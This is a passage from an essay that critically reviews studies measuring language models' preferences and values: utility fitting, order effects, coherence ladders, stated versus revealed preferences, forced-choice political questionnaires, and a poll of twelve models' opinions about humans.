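Some sets of choices don't fit this formula. Suppose a language model chooses a kayak over a bicycle 90% of the time, and a bicycle over an umbrella 90% of the time. With equal variances, the two gaps add up to 2.56 standard deviations, so the model should choose the kayak over the umbrella 99.5% of the time. Unequal variances can lower this figure, but never below 90%. If the model chose the kayak over the umbrella only 60% of the time, no utilities would fit all three results.

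The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and those models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and several changes of phrasing and option labels. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are at least good evidence that the choices weren't arbitrary.

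A good fit is less informative about how strong the preferences are. If a model always picks the outcome it prefers, its choices show how it ranks the outcomes, but not how much more it prefers one to another.

### What a 50% split means

If the pooled answers split evenly, the formula gives both outcomes the same average utility, which suggests indifference. But very different behaviour can produce an even split:

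| Behaviour | Chose $x$ when it came first | Chose $x$ when it came second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies by chance | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Always picks option A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks A whichever way the options are ordered is expressing indifference, because the forced format leaves it no better way to do so. In one example, GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between a car and \$3,000. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was raised to \$10,000 and the car when the sum was lowered to \$1,000. The order decided the answer only when the two options were close in value. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers from both orders predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without pooling.

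This is a good argument for pooling, but weaker evidence that models express indifference by always picking A. A constant bias towards A, the kind the log-odds calculation separates from content, would also show up mainly when the preference is weak.

Pooling can also hide a preference, because a strong order effect pulls the pooled figure towards 50%. Testers should therefore report the result for each order as well as the pooled result.

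The tester can also check for exact indifference by raising the sum. If \$3,000 and the car were worth exactly the same to GPT-4o, \$3,100 should be worth more than the car, and the model should take the money in both orders. If it still picked A every time at \$3,100 and \$3,500, "indifferent" would be the wrong description. Either the model would have no settled ranking of cars and sums in this range, or its bias towards A would outweigh small differences in value.

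### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used such improvements to test whether preferences carry over to new choices. They turned statements from *Utility Engineering* into ladders of seven versions that differ in one property. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from very deep to very mild. If a model prefers the original version to some other statement, it should also prefer a better version to that statement. They had GPT-5.5 check in several ways that the versions were in a sensible order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

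They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking 20 times per pair, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and each fixed statement, which should never fall as the versions get better. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass the test, but the series would fail if the fifth were 48%, because that is lower than the fourth.

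The table gives the share of series that passed for the models they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The GPT-5.4 models did much better with reasoning, two other models changed little, and GLM-4.5 did worse. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

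When the models had to choose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. A model might still prefer a mild recession to a deep one, and the deep recession to some third outcome, but prefer the third outcome to the mild recession.

These results may be consistent with a cycle rate below 1%, because the series test is harder. Three random outcomes from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, whereas neighbouring versions on a ladder are close by design. A series also has six steps and fails if there is a fall at any of them. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a fall, about 60% of the series would pass.

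The pass rate is also a rough measure of coherence because a flat series passes. If a model prefers the fixed statement to all seven versions, its win rate stays at 0% and so never falls. This can be reasonable when the fixed statement is much better, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and notably flat win rates. With reasoning, only 58% of its series showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

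At the other extreme, GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict the next token, passed 10% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from token probabilities rather than by counting answers, so exact ties were presumably rare and a tiny dip was enough to fail a series. The scoring method may therefore explain much of its low score.

They also found that models were less coherent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species, and suggested that the training text contains more disagreement about the first two. But the test had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, too few to support general claims about these subjects.

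### General principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle and then choose against it. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models. They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and gave them a set of concrete scenarios for each question. They then measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. A model that endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases but follows it in six of ten scenarios has a difference of 0.4.

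The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to be left out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, despite the forced format. The model did make choices in the concrete scenarios.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also chose to steer a self-driving car away from five pedestrians and into one other person, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation from the stated principle, but someone who would sacrifice one person to save five needn't be willing to sacrifice two.

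Comparing two scenarios can be more informative. When GPT-4.1 chose a dating partner for "Peter", it picked the very attractive woman over the one with a higher income. For "Kate", whose options had the same looks and salaries, it picked the man with the higher income. Asked to explain the choice for Kate, it cited compatibility and stability, although the only relevant change was gender. The general question for this pair was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing partners. That question is about human behaviour, so the answer doesn't state a preference of the model's that its choices could contradict.

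The "revealed" preferences here are still answers to hypothetical questions. A better test of how the model acts would give it a real task, such as ranking job applications, in which the principle matters but the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Lifting the forced format

Many studies of models' political opinions use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies that gave language models the test had pressed them to pick one of the four options. When they left out the instruction to choose, all ten models they tested often replied without picking an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the most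 compliant model didn't about a quarter of the time.

In 95 of 100 such replies sampled, the models stressed that they couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 they gave arguments for both sides. So a forced answer replaces what these models would otherwise have said, and it shows at most that a model accepts a statement in order to fill in a form.

The forced answers also depended on the wording. Röttger and colleagues gave two models ten versions of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Depending on the version, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Both models ran at a temperature of 0, so a tester who repeated a single version 20 times would probably have found near-perfect agreement among the answers to each statement.

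Next, they had the same two models write short texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. The majority position changed on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement in the questionnaire to disagreement in the text. More noise in the texts would probably have produced some changes in the other direction as well. The pattern suggests that the questionnaire format made the models more likely to agree, or that the writing task made them more likely to disagree.

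Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers. A tester could therefore place the same model closer to one country or another by changing the format of the questions.

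*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. A later study revisited this claim by having GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but answered "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that option.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format produced the apparent ranking. But developers may have trained GPT-4o to avoid ranking people by nationality, and it might choose the neutral option whenever it can, even if something in it favours some countries. Asking about unequal numbers of people would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save 20 people in one country over 10 in another, even when it has a neutral option. If GPT-4o answered "No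 preference", it would be declining to compare, and its neutral answers would be weak evidence of how it values lives.

Some researchers still use the forced format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparisons of models. It cites a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way politically on different questionnaires, and it limits its own conclusions to positions on this test. This is compatible with the results of Röttger and colleagues. Both of their models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the compass in all ten versions, although their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. An average over 62 statements can lean reliably in one direction even when many of the individual answers are unstable.

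Newer models still differ widely from one another on the World Values Survey, according to the investor Tunguz's summary of a test of 25 models by *The Economist*. Some may give more stable answers than the models of 2024 did. In Huang's experiment with moral dilemmas, GPT-5.4-mini gave nearly the same answers to different forms of a question even when it was close to undecided. Stability needs to be checked for each model and each set of questions.

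### Twelve models and one opinion about humans

In October 2026, the website ModelCompare asked 12 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three times each for their most controversial opinion about humans. It told them to give their own view instead of summarizing other people's. According to Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans*, 29 of the 35 answers ModelCompare collected were essentially that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. Seven models gave this answer all three times, and every model gave it at least once.

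The 83% agreement is more remarkable than 83% yes on a yes/no question would be, because this question was open and the models could have said almost anything. With only two options, random answers would agree about half the time. The result is good evidence that these models commonly reply to this prompt with this theme.

However, the count depends on how broadly one defines the theme, and the researchers grouped the answers by hand. Tom's Guide quotes Grok 4.7's answer that humans "would rather be wrong together than right alone", which clearly fits. But in its description, Gemini's answer was that people use their intelligence to defend decisions made by instinct, and DeepSeek's was that people are better at rationalizing their beliefs than examining them. Someone could hold either view without thinking that belonging is involved. If the full answers don't mention groups, a stricter definition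 would give a lower count. Two people could sort the answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them, to show how much the count depends on judgement.

Three answers reveal very little about a single model. Even if all three are the same, they are compatible with a model that gives that answer only 29% of the time, using the same kind of 95% interval as for 20 yeses in a row. The 35 answers are also not 35 independent opinions, because they come from 12 models that have probably learned from many of the same texts about human psychology.

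The prompt also accounts for much of the agreement. It assumed that each model has opinions about humans and asked for the most controversial one, so a mild or favourable view was an unlikely reply. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a favourable view in one of its three answers, which said that people are kinder than they give themselves credit for. Few themes are provocative without insulting any particular group, and human conformity is a familiar one. ModelCompare didn't test other instructions, so we can't tell how much the models would agree if the prompt left out the word "controversial". When it asked six image generators to illustrate their most controversial opinions, 10 of the 12 pictures showed people as consumers obsessed with technology and damaging the planet, a criticism that wasn't central to any of the text answers.

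The count also doesn't show that the models would agree with the statement if asked directly. A model can name an opinion as its most controversial one and still answer "no" or "it depends" to "Do people care more about belonging than about truth?" A tester could check this by asking that question and its opposite in separate conversations, with the options in both orders. They could also ask for the model's most generous opinion about humans, or for any opinion, and count how often conformity comes up.

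The opinion that people care more about belonging than truth is partly about facts, unlike an opinion about the beauty of a bridge. In some psychology experiments, actors give an obviously wrong answer and researchers record how often the participant goes along with it. The tester could describe such experiments to the models, ask them to predict the results, and check whether their stated probabilities are calibrated. A model that really held this opinion should predict high rates of conformity. If a model that had stated the opinion predicted no more conformity than one that had praised human independence, the opinion would have had little influence on what it expects people to do.
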